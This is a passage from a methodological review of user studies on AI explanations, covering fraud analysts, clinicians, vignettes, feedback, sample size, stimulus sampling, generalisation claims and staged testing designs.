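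The second experiment had only three participants, although they were all the analysts available for this work. Its conditions also ran in a fixed order: no score, then the score, then SHAP and the other explanations, and finally the placebos. Analysts were slower with SHAP than with random features, but they may have learned to ignore the explanations by the time they reached the placebos. Some of the score's benefit could also be practice, since analysts worked without it first. The explanations came after the score, so practice should have favoured them over the score alone. This makes it harder to dismiss the slowdowns seen with explanations.

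Even this experiment differed somewhat from normal work. The purchases were historical, so nobody lost money when an analyst got one wrong. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than reviewing live purchases, because there were fewer to review in the time available. In the preprint, Amarasinghe and colleagues mention that some analysts checked the feature values listed in the explanations, which they might not have had time to do on the job. If so, the explanations would slow analysts down less at work but would also have less chance to help.

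The safest reading is that these explanations did not make these analysts much more accurate. The interval of −4 to +4 points rules out the 7-point gain from 2021, but not the gain of about 1 point we would expect from Haag's meta-analysis. A gain that small might not be worth 10 extra seconds per purchase.

### Clinicians and written cases

Medicine has a large literature that ranges from surveys to tests in working hospitals, but no comparable pair of experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. In 21, the clinicians only inspected the explanations or gave opinions about them. Another 12 were controlled experiments with diagnostic tasks, and only four took place in a clinical setting with real or nearly real patient encounters.

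In one of the four studies, 45 physicians in an emergency department used an AI with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. By contrast, 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy reported an improvement.

Another of the four studies found a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres, so the benefits do not always disappear in real hospitals. The two deployments differed in specialty and in the design of the explanations. Many of the 34 studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI, so the explanations may have contributed little to the improvements. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, for example, their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added as an explanation. The last increase was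 not significant.

A likely reason for the emergency department result is that physicians there can also examine the patient, take a history and order another test. In many experiments, participants have only an image or a few paragraphs of text, plus the AI. The AI and its explanation then make up a larger share of the available information, and may look more useful than they would be at the bedside.

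Written cases, usually called vignettes, are the most common way to simplify a clinical decision. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026), a vignette study of AI models, lists information that vignettes omit, including nonverbal cues and the patient's history over time.

Clinicians may need information that a simplified scenario leaves out to judge an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 heart specialists and other professionals about a prototype that warns when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. Each of them saw three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient: SHAP, counterfactuals and a rule. Twelve ranked SHAP first. But they saw only a single snapshot of the patient. One cardiologist objected that a risk of 83% meant little without knowing how much it had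 changed, and another wanted to see how several of the blood values had developed.

Haas and colleagues had hoped to run an application-grounded evaluation, but the prototype was not yet in use. They had trained the model on only 173 observations and state that the model isn't adequate for clinical care. Their interviews are useful for finding improvements to the display, such as adding normal ranges to the SHAP chart, but can't show whether cardiologists would still prefer SHAP after a month of use or whether it would help them choose which patients to call.

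The choice of written scenario can affect participants' answers. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave 68 clinicians one of three vignettes, each about 240 to 320 words long. In one, an AI recommended an unusual treatment in intensive care. In another, an emergency team under time pressure disagreed with an AI. In the third, a cancer patient, a doctor and an AI were choosing a treatment. The average rating for explainability was 3.9 out of 5 in the emergency scenario and about 4.5 in the other two. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

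A researcher who had used only one of these scenarios could not have known that the explainability rating depended on it. Time pressure might explain the lower rating, but the scenarios differed in other ways too. And the clinicians only read about time pressure. Someone with a few minutes to fill in a questionnaire may want a thorough explanation that they would never open during an emergency. (The questions on explainability also fitted together poorly, particularly in the cancer scenario, so the ratings are a rough measure of anything.)

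Vignettes can still be used in a randomised experiment. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is systematically biased. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

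Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain is relative to having no AI, so it does not show how much the explanations added. The result about explanations for the biased model is more informative, because the study included a randomised group that saw the same kind of predictions without explanations.

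It is less clear that a biased model would do as much damage on a ward. A wrong answer to a vignette could not harm a patient, and larger rewards for correct work reduced over-reliance in one of the experiments described earlier. Clinicians with a real patient might therefore check the AI more carefully, and they would have more information to check it against. But they would also be busier and more tired, which could make them rely on it more. The experiment shows that explanations can fail to protect clinicians from a biased model, but the figure of 11.3 points was measured only on vignettes.

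### Feedback and learning over time

People who use an AI system at work for months can learn when it tends to be wrong, but participants in experiments seldom get that chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), the reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' data, examined how the 74 studies handled learning. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten studies had any conditions with such feedback, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

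The results differed depending on feedback. The reanalysis measured synergy, which is how much better people and AI did together than the better of the two alone:

| | Effect sizes | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The gap between the two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because explanations become useful once people can connect them with outcomes. For example, a credit officer who gets feedback might notice that the model is usually wrong when its main reason for rejecting someone is a short employment history.

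The evidence for this is only suggestive. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those that offered it may also have had easier tasks or weaker AI models. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, but the positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes from at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. Synergy also doesn't measure what an explanation adds. It depends heavily on how the AI's accuracy compares with people's, as Vaccaro and colleagues had already found.

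Credit officers get late and incomplete feedback on their decisions. An experiment that reveals the right answer after every case could therefore overstate how much they would learn at work, and one without feedback could understate it. In their normal jobs, the fraud analysts received periodic reviews of their performance, including specific purchases they had got wrong, and they named this as an important difference from the experiment.

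Experience could also make explanations less useful. One of the fraud analysts said that if the explanations didn't make sense, they would stop using them and work faster. Another read each explanation carefully and expected to get quicker as trust developed. If both are right, the 14 to 16 seconds would shrink over time for opposite reasons, and only the second analyst would still benefit from the explanations. A brief experiment averages these early reactions and can't show how analysts' use of explanations changes over time.

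Ud Din and colleagues found no study of medical imaging that followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learn to rely on the AI appropriately, tire of reading explanations, or lose some of their own skill. They also found that almost no studies measured what happened to patients.

### The case for simplified studies

Some of the simplifications that look least realistic are there for good reasons. Balancing the fraud sample, for example, makes estimates of how many frauds analysts catch more precise. At the real fraud rate, 500 purchases contain only about 75 frauds, so an estimate that analysts catch 49% of them has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If half the purchases are fraudulent, the sample contains 250 frauds and the margin falls to about 6 points. Getting 250 frauds at the real rate would take almost 1,700 purchases per condition, which is a heavy workload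 for three analysts.

Researchers who oversample rare cases can weight the results back to the real rate, as in the LIME calculation. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020) tested an AI system for triage and diagnosis on vignettes, partly because covering rare diseases would otherwise require an enormous trial. The paper reweighted its results by how common each disease is, and cautioned that the original figures did not measure real-world accuracy. Reweighting assumes that people would treat each kind of case the same way if the mix were different. That assumption may not hold, since the analysts kept blocking about a fifth of purchases even when half were fraudulent.

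Simplified studies are also safer. Testing whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model requires showing them a biased model, which no hospital should do with real patients. The same goes for planting errors in real loan decisions. Ud Din and colleagues found only six imaging studies that explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. In one, clinicians accepted the AI's answer 86% of the time even when the researchers had chosen cases it misclassified. A hospital would want to know this before deployment, even if the exact percentage would differ on its wards.

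Third, simple studies make causes easier to identify. The emergency physicians may have kept their diagnoses because they ignored the heatmaps, because the heatmaps added no new information, or because they had already decided. A controlled experiment can separate these possibilities by varying what people see and when. Ud Din and colleagues therefore consider controlled experiments the strongest causal evidence in their review, although they want more trials in clinical settings.

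Even a realistic study needs a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanations. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, which Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, five anaesthetists used recorded data from real operations to predict when a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with an AI's predictions and SHAP explanations than without them. The experts, the task and the data were all close to real practice, but nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come from the predictions alone. Researchers can learn less about anaesthetists from an online experiment about hotel reviews, but if it includes an AI-only condition, they can tell whether the explanations made a difference.

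## Few participants, few cases, one model: the scope of studies and of their conclusions

Most research on AI explanations involves no user study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts in a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test or interview with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had evaluated an explanation method with human participants.

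The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the search found human studies only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Peters and Carman found 220 papers with user studies in a search that ended in July 2022. If all 220 were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 1.2%. Suh and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had an evaluation with users. The 0.7% is therefore a poor estimate, but Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine in ten studies, the share would be only 7%.

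Some of the 128 evaluations were also very limited. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several others used only two or three domain experts. Many researchers just asked participants whether the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

### What a study of 100 people can detect

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 121 user studies of systems such as recommenders and decision aids, from searches that ended in January 2024. The studies had between 3 and 680 participants, with an average of 95, and 81 of them (67%) had fewer than 100. The standard deviation was 126, so a few large studies pull the average up and the typical study was probably a good deal smaller than 95. (Twenty of the studies were purely qualitative,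 and small samples are normal for those.)

An experiment with 50 people in an AI-only condition and 50 in a condition with explanations estimates the difference between the groups with a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. In Haag's meta-analysis, the average added effect of explanations was 0.09 standard deviations. If that is the true effect, the experiment has about a 7% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 5% if explanations had no effect. It would need about 3,900 people in total to have an 80% chance.

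A significant result from such a small experiment overstates the effect, because the measured effect has to be about 0.4 to reach significance, more than four times the true one. A reader who sees only the significant results of small studies will think that explanations work much better than they do.

### How broadly researchers generalise

A small study does no harm if its conclusions are suitably narrow. Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers to check whether researchers limit their conclusions in this way. They found that 194 papers (88.2%), including all 27 purely qualitative ones, gave no reason for their sample size. Peters and Carman would have accepted almost any reason, including a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size), the size of earlier studies or a lack of money. For interviews, they also accepted saturation,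 the point at which further participants contribute no new ideas. Only 11 of the 220 papers described their research as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the lack of a reason.

Peters and Carman classed the conclusions of 150 papers (68.2%) as "unrestricted". They did so if a paper's abstract, results, discussion or conclusion contained at least one claim about people, users or experts in general, or one that otherwise suggested the result holds across groups, contexts or times. For example, they counted "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'" as unrestricted, but would have counted "Explanations led participants to view errors as being 'less incorrect'" as restricted.

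Under this strict rule, a single broad sentence was enough to count a paper as unrestricted, however careful the rest of it was. Peters and Carman reason that authors revise their papers many times, so a broad claim that survives is one they think is warranted. But scientists often use the present tense out of habit, and one of the unrestricted examples would have passed with "tended" instead of "tend". The 68.2% is better read as the share of papers with at least one overly broad sentence than as the share whose authors believe their results hold for everyone. Broad sentences still matter, because other people may repeat them without the details.

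One might expect broad claims to come from larger samples if researchers made them only when their data supported them. Among the 126 quantitative papers, the correlation between broad conclusions and sample size was 0.17 and not significant (p = .061). When Peters and Carman excluded preprints that had not been peer reviewed, it was 0.21 and significant (p = .027). The two estimates are almost the same, so the change in significance means little. Both are compatible with a weak link, so Peters and Carman's statement that there was "no evidence" of one is slightly too strong.

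Even a strong link wouldn't justify the broad claims, since a larger sample from one online platform reveals nothing more about people who don't use it. Researchers often didn't know much about the people they did have. In 107 of the 152 studies with only lay users (70.4%), there was no sign that anyone had checked for a technical background, and 84 of those 107 papers still drew unrestricted conclusions. (The same authors' review of cultural bias found a similar pattern with Western samples.)

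### Ten cases and a thousand people

An experiment with thousands of randomly chosen participants could still generalise poorly if it showed them only ten loan applications, because so few may not represent the applications a bank will receive next year.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the problem with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports that a certain brain region responds more strongly to three particular nouns, including "chair", than to three particular verbs, including "run". The other reports the same difference for nouns and verbs in general. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. It treats the participants as a sample from a larger population (a "random factor") and the words as the only ones of interest (a "fixed factor").

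Psychologists call this the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy, where a stimulus is anything researchers show to participants. Clark described it in 1973, but *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) noted that researchers still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account, despite numerous warnings.

The effect of an explanation can easily vary between cases. The persuasive explanation in the earlier example raised accuracy by 5 points on cases where the AI was right and lowered it by 15 where the AI was wrong. Suppose that, across all of a bank's applications, the added effect has a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment shows the same k applications to n people, half of them with explanations, and individual scores have a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the average effect is then

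√(15²/k + 4s²/n).

The number of people appears only in the second term, so recruiting more of them does not reduce the first. However many people take part, the standard error is at least 15/√10 = 4.7 points with ten applications and 1.5 points with 100.

The usual analysis leaves out the first term. The table shows what difference this makes with ten applications if s is 15 points:

| People | Standard error in the usual analysis | Standard error for new applications |
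|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 4.8 points |

If 1,000 people improve by 3 points on average, the usual analysis gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points. That interval is correct for other people judging the same ten applications, but the interval for other applications runs from roughly −7 to +13 points.

Recruiting more people also makes a false positive more likely. Even if the explanation has no average effect across the bank's applications, the usual analysis will find a significant effect about 30% of the time with 100 people and 70% of the time with 1,000, because the larger study measures the peculiarities of its ten applications more precisely. Repeating the experiment with new people and the same applications would probably produce the same false positive. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants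 Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) therefore argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants.

A correct analysis avoids the false alarms, but it can't make up for having too few cases. If the true average gain is 5 points, a study with ten applications has about a 16% chance of detecting it, even with unlimited participants. With 100 applications, the chance rises to about 90%. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show the same kind of limit on statistical power for experiments with 8 and 32 stimuli. They note that many researchers expect that enough participants will solve any power problem, and cite one research area in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

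The assumed figure of 15 points may be too high. The rough calculation from Haag's meta-analysis gave a standard deviation of about 2 points for the true effects of different studies. If a typical study used 20 cases and these differences came only from the choice of cases, the standard deviation of the effect between cases would be about 8.5 points. Studies also differ in other ways, so the variation between cases would be smaller than that. But even 8.5 points would mean a standard error of at least 2.7 points for a study with ten cases, while the average added effect in Haag's data was only about 1 point.

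Gaube and colleagues' study included 223 doctors but analysed only six chest X-rays. If the effect varied between X-rays by the same 8.5 points, the standard error with six X-rays would be at least 3.5 points, about as large as the gain that annotations gave the radiologists. The effect may have varied less than this, because accuracy was high on most of the X-rays. Still, another six could plausibly have given a noticeably different result.

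It is unclear how much this problem has distorted research on explanations. Westfall and colleagues found that 63 of 100 randomly chosen brain imaging experiments should have treated their stimuli as a sample. In most of the datasets they reanalysed, the usual analysis inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. However, the usual analysis is correct when every participant sees a completely different set of cases.

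### One dataset, one model, one display

Researchers usually show people at least a few cases, but often use only one dataset, one AI model and one explanation display. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, found that researchers often didn't justify their choice of task type or discuss how it affected the generalisability of their results.

The calculation for cases also applies to AI models, with a sample of one. If the added effect of an explanation varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, a study of one model has a standard error of at least 2 points for a new model, however many people and cases it includes. The study also can't estimate that standard deviation, which requires at least two models. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend "stimulus sampling", the use of several instances of a category, whenever the instances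 might differ from one another. Explanations do differ, as shown by the 17-point gap in accuracy on the law-school questions between readers of ChatGPT-5's explanations and readers of human experts' explanations.

Some studies use no real model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies it covered used simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers control when the AI is wrong, and several of the experiments described earlier depended on that. But a real lending model might make most of its mistakes on a recognisable group, such as self-employed applicants, and credit officers could learn to watch for that group. If researchers scatter the errors at random, participants have no such pattern to learn.

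In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Yarkoni extends the argument from stimuli to tasks and research sites. He argues that researchers who ignore these sources of variation get far too many false positives and make broad verbal claims that have little to do with the quantities they estimated. In *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), Lakens, Tunç and Tunç reply that his approach can't work for the abstract concepts psychologists study, because nobody can define every way to put such a concept into practice.

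Both points seem right for AI explanations, but for different questions. A bank can define the cases it cares about, which are its future applications, and probably has a short list of models it might buy. It makes sense to treat the cases and models in a study as samples from these sets. Nobody can list every possible explanation display, so no sample of displays could statistically support a claim about explanations in general. Researchers can still test such a claim by looking for displays where it fails.

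### What small studies can establish

Small studies are good at finding problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A study with 15 participants has a 96% chance of encountering a problem that affects one user in five, and even a study with five has a 67% chance. These figures hold if the participants resemble the eventual users and the researchers recognise the problem when they see it.

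Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, did not need a large sample to find two problems before their main experiment on parole decisions. They showed draft charts to a handful of people, who struggled with a pop-up note about the consequences of an AI's bias, so they added an introductory video. In their pilots, they also found that English speakers outside the US had trouble with American descriptions of crimes, so they recruited only people who were born and living in the US.

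In a small study, finding no problems is much less informative than finding one. If none of 15 participants has trouble with an explanation, up to 18% of similar users still might. Small studies also give imprecise estimates of how common something is. Twelve of the 15 professionals in Haas and colleagues' heart-failure study ranked SHAP first, but even if the 15 had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of professionals who would do so runs from 52% to 96%. The study also included only one patient.

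A few participants can be enough to refute a general claim. Suh and colleagues found that many papers without user tests stated or implied that their explanations were intuitively clear, for example because they were short or in plain language. If three credit officers misread such an explanation, that would show it isn't clear to everyone. But if all three understood it, that would be weak evidence that other people would too, especially if the three had helped to develop it. Suh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood methods they had helped create.

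Interviews can also uncover reasons, whose validity doesn't depend on how many people give them. A single mushroom expert could have raised the objection about species in Bobek and colleagues' study, and anyone can check it against what is known about mushrooms and the features in the model. A bank could ask whether its own model leaves out something that credit officers consider decisive. If so, it has grounds to expect a similar reaction, even without sampling its officers. The strength of this inference depends on how closely the two situations match, and it gives no estimate of how many officers would object.

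Peters and Carman accept that qualitative studies often don't aim to generalise statistically, and that working with fewer people can give researchers more insight into each person's experience. But they excluded studies with five or fewer participants as too small to be valid. This rule would have excluded the payment-fraud experiments, which tested all three available analysts on hundreds of purchases. That is a better sample for predicting how these analysts will handle future purchases than 500 online participants and ten purchases.

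### A broad title and a narrow study

In Daish and colleagues' main experiment, 48 lay people recruited online decided whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. The sample had equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias between ethnic groups, broken down by feature. The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random-number generator supplied the figures in the charts.

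Daish and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. They studied one kind of decision and one type of unfairness, with non-experts in the US, and they say it is unclear whether the benefits would persist in other domains, among experts or with an AI that performs well. Their title says that fairness explanations improve fairness in human-AI decision making, and only the subtitle mentions parole. Peters and Carman's rule doesn't cover titles, but the paper would probably still count as unrestricted under it, because the abstract says the findings demonstrate that such interfaces "can meaningfully shape user behavior".

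The title is also vague about the comparison. According to the abstract, the charts significantly reduced bias compared with unaided decisions, but only "marginally" improved fairness over recommendations without charts. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Yet the paper's conclusion describes decisions with the charts as significantly fairer than both alternatives.

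A more serious problem is that participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition. Daish and colleagues measured bias partly by the gap between a participant's accuracy for male and female candidates, or for Black and white ones, ignoring its direction. An unbiased person who makes random mistakes will still have a gap, usually a larger one when there are fewer decisions. The table compares the reported gaps with those that unbiased participants would produce by chance if they were right 60% of the time, as participants were in all three conditions.

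| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap expected by chance | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 24.5 points | 26.6 points |
| With AI | 16 | 19 points | 17.2 points | 16.7 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 14 points | 11.0 points | 11.1 points |

The reported gaps are slightly smaller than those chance alone would produce, and as the number of decisions grows, both shrink at nearly the same rate. The charts may have had a small effect, but the different numbers of decisions could explain most or all of the apparent improvement. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant distortion from this part of the design, but that is hard to reconcile with the table.

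The other main benefit they report may have a similar cause. The share of each participant's parole denials that were correct averaged 45% when participants decided alone and 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates went on to reoffend, and participants who decided alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% average suggests that participants who denied parole to nobody were counted as 0%, which would happen more often with 8 decisions than with 32.

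Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would have fixed both problems, but recruiting more lay participants, or recruiting parole officers instead, would not have fixed either.

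## Study designs that support wider claims, and what they cost

No single design deals with all of these problems, and the more convincing ones usually need more professionals, who are hard to recruit. But some improvements take almost no extra money or effort.

### Stating where a result should hold

The least demanding option is for researchers to state where they expect a result to hold. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons and colleagues (2017) proposed that every empirical psychology paper do this in its discussion section. They argued that readers will otherwise assume the broadest possible generalisation.

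Gaube and colleagues' title, for example, is "Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays". A version with constraints might read:

Internal medicine and emergency physicians in the US and Canada diagnosed six chest X-rays more accurately when correct advice came with an annotation marking the finding. The benefit should extend to other physicians who read chest X-rays without specialist training, and to X-rays of similar difficulty. It may not hold when the advice is sometimes wrong or when physicians are under time pressure.

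This is longer and less impressive, but it also commits the researchers to saying which conditions matter. According to FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a glossary entry from a project on open research, readers should assume that any condition the authors leave out makes no theoretical difference. If emergency physicians in Spain gained nothing from the annotations, that would count against the rewritten claim, and the researchers could not then say that the country mattered. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) similarly argues that stating constraints in advance settles what counts as a direct replication.

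However, the statement adds no evidence. Researchers have to guess which conditions matter, and a limited claim can still rest on a biased comparison. The practice also seems far from universal in neighbouring fields. A review of 919 brain-imaging studies from 2019 found that only 19.4% identified a target population, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary in *New Content From Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* (2025).

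### Crossing tasks with groups of people

Gaube and colleagues compared two groups of doctors on one task, while Wang and Yin compared two tasks using lay participants. A study that combines both comparisons can separate the effect of the task from the effect of expertise.

Suppose credit officers and payment-fraud analysts each judge both loan applications and online purchases. Half of each group sees the AI's predictions with explanations, and the other half sees only the predictions. Everyone is an expert at one task and close to a novice at the other. The added effects of the explanation, in percentage points of accuracy, might be (with invented numbers):

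| | Loan applications | Online purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Credit officers | −1 | +8 |
| Fraud analysts | +5 | +2 |

The effect of expertise is the average for people doing their own job minus the average for people doing the other job:

(−1 + 2)/2 − (8 + 5)/2 = −6 points.

The effect of the task is the average for purchases minus the average for loans:

(8 + 2)/2 − (−1 + 5)/2 = +3 points.

Without the crossed design, a reader might compare a study of novices judging loans (+5) with one of fraud analysts judging purchases (+2). The difference of −3 would be only half the effect of expertise, because gains are larger on purchases and offset the other half.

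The design assumes that the AI's accuracy and the type of explanation are the same for both tasks. If expertise matters more for one task than for the other, the −6 is still a valid average, but the +3 partly reflects that difference. With only two tasks, the experiment can show that loans and purchases differ, but not why.

Measuring the effect of expertise also requires many professionals. With 100 officers and 100 analysts, and a standard deviation of 10 points for individual scores, the 95% interval around the effect extends about 4 points either way. A study of that size could detect a 6-point effect but not a 3-point one. Halving the interval would take 800 professionals, more than three times as many as in Gaube and colleagues' study.

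### Sampling cases and models, and reweighting people

Researchers can test more cases without giving participants more work by showing each person a different random 20 applications from a pool of 400, instead of showing everyone the same 20. If the effect of an explanation varies between applications by 15 points, as in the earlier example, the error due to the choice of cases falls from 15/√20 = 3.4 points to 15/√400 = 0.75 points. However, researchers then need outcomes and explanations for all 400 applications, and individual scores become somewhat noisier because some people get harder cases.

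Testing several AI models also helps a study support wider claims. If the effect of explanations has a standard deviation of 2 points across models, dividing the participants among four models reduces that source of error from 2 points to 1. This is worth doing for a claim about lending models in general, but not for a bank that has already bought a model and only needs results for that one.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample several features at once. Researchers list every combination that interests them and test a random selection. For example, three models, four displays and five types of loan give 60 combinations, and testing a random 20 can support an estimate for all 60. The estimate covers only the listed combinations, so it would not extend to a fifth display. The procedure comes from work on simulated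 participants, but it would also suit studies of people.

Reweighting corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people, provided that the study includes every relevant group and that effects within each group carry over. Its cost is precision. A common approximation for how many equally weighted participants a weighted sample is worth is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 90% of the 300 people in a study are novices, but only 10% of people in the target workplace are, the results can be reweighted to match the workplace. Each novice gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and each specialist a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which reduces the effective sample size to about 37. If half of the participants had been specialists, the effective sample size after weighting would have been about 183. Researchers who know their target population therefore do much better to recruit participants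 who match it than to reweight the results later.

The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends multilevel models, even for a single experiment, in *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*. These models estimate the effect in each group partly from the other groups' results, which makes the estimates for small groups less noisy. But such a model would pull the specialists' estimate of −2 points towards the novices' +6, and could easily make it positive. This shift would improve the estimate if the −2 was a fluke, but it would be a serious mistake if specialists really do respond differently.

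### Replication

Replication is the standard protection against chance results, but research on AI explanations has "few instances of reproduction or replication studies", according to the abstract of a talk by Nava Tintarev in *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar. This was her assessment, not a count by the seminar. Tintarev and her colleagues had run a series of replications on systems that make recommendations to groups. She drew attention to design choices such as the baseline, the complexity of the task, and whether the same people went through all conditions.

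Inconsistent measures make replications harder to compare. In another talk at the seminar, Timo Speith reported preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, which had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. A replication may disagree with the original study only because it measures "understanding" differently.

Gelman argues that all replications are conceptual replications, because something always differs from the original. How much differs still matters. Repeating a study as closely as possible tests whether the result was a fluke, while changing one feature tests whether that feature matters. The second payment-fraud experiment changed several features at once, so it could not clearly test whether the first result was a fluke or whether any one feature mattered.

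Both kinds of replication need large samples. If an original study and its replication each have 400 people, the 95% interval around the difference between their results extends 0.28 standard deviations either way, about three times the average added effect in Haag's meta-analysis. A small replication that finds no effect usually can't show that the effect has disappeared.

### Testing in stages

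Few teams can afford to test every promising explanation on professionals. They can save professionals' time by running cheaper tests first and stopping if those results are discouraging.

The first stage needs no participants. Guo and colleagues calculate the most anyone could gain from using the case data. In their chest X-ray example, ideal use of the data raises the expected payoff by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over the best decision that ignores the individual patient. If the gain had been 1%, there would have been little reason to design an explanation. Next, they recommend a pilot in which people decide without explanations, to measure how much complementary information an explanation could still offer. A bank whose officers already use an AI may have the necessary decisions on file, although it won't know how the rejected loans would have turned out.

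The team can then test the remaining explanations on a proxy task, and the best of those with real users. Screening saves money but also discards some good explanations. Suppose three of ten candidates would help officers, and the proxy task passes 80% of the useful ones and 30% of the rest. On average, 4.5 candidates reach the officers, including 2.4 of the three useful ones, and the cost of that stage falls by more than half. If the proxy task passed 45% of both kinds, it would save just as much but lose more than half of the useful explanations, which is no better than choosing candidates at random.

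The properties to screen for depend on what people will use the explanation to do. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate 12 properties from 1 to 5 for several uses, including supporting decisions, auditing a model and learning about a subject.

Faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects how the AI works, ranked first overall, but communicating the AI's uncertainty ranked first for decision support. Completeness, or how much of the model's reasoning the explanation covers, averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. Comprehensibility averaged 3.60 for auditing and 4.07 for decision support.

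Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings as weights. Suppose a detailed explanation scores 5 for completeness and 2 for comprehensibility, and a simple one scores 2 and 5. Using only these two properties, the weighted totals are:

| | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation | 24.8 | 28.6 |
| Simple explanation | 27.0 | 26.6 |

The simple explanation scores higher for decision support and the detailed one for auditing. But the weights are based on opinions, and the nutrition experiments showed that people can prefer explanations that help them less. Liao and colleagues also warn that the ratings may not match people's behaviour. The ratings can reasonably guide what to screen for, but they are a weak basis for deciding which explanation to deploy.

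The specialists' ratings depended on the use, such as decision support or auditing, but did not differ significantly between five applications, including lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. Findings may therefore carry over better between decision support in two different applications than between decision support and auditing in the same bank. But each specialist rated only one application, and about seven specialists per application are far too few to show that the application doesn't matter.

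### Trained algorithms as participants

Simulated participants make screening cheaper still. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained a separate algorithm for each type of explanation on examples labelled with the right answers, then tested it on new examples.

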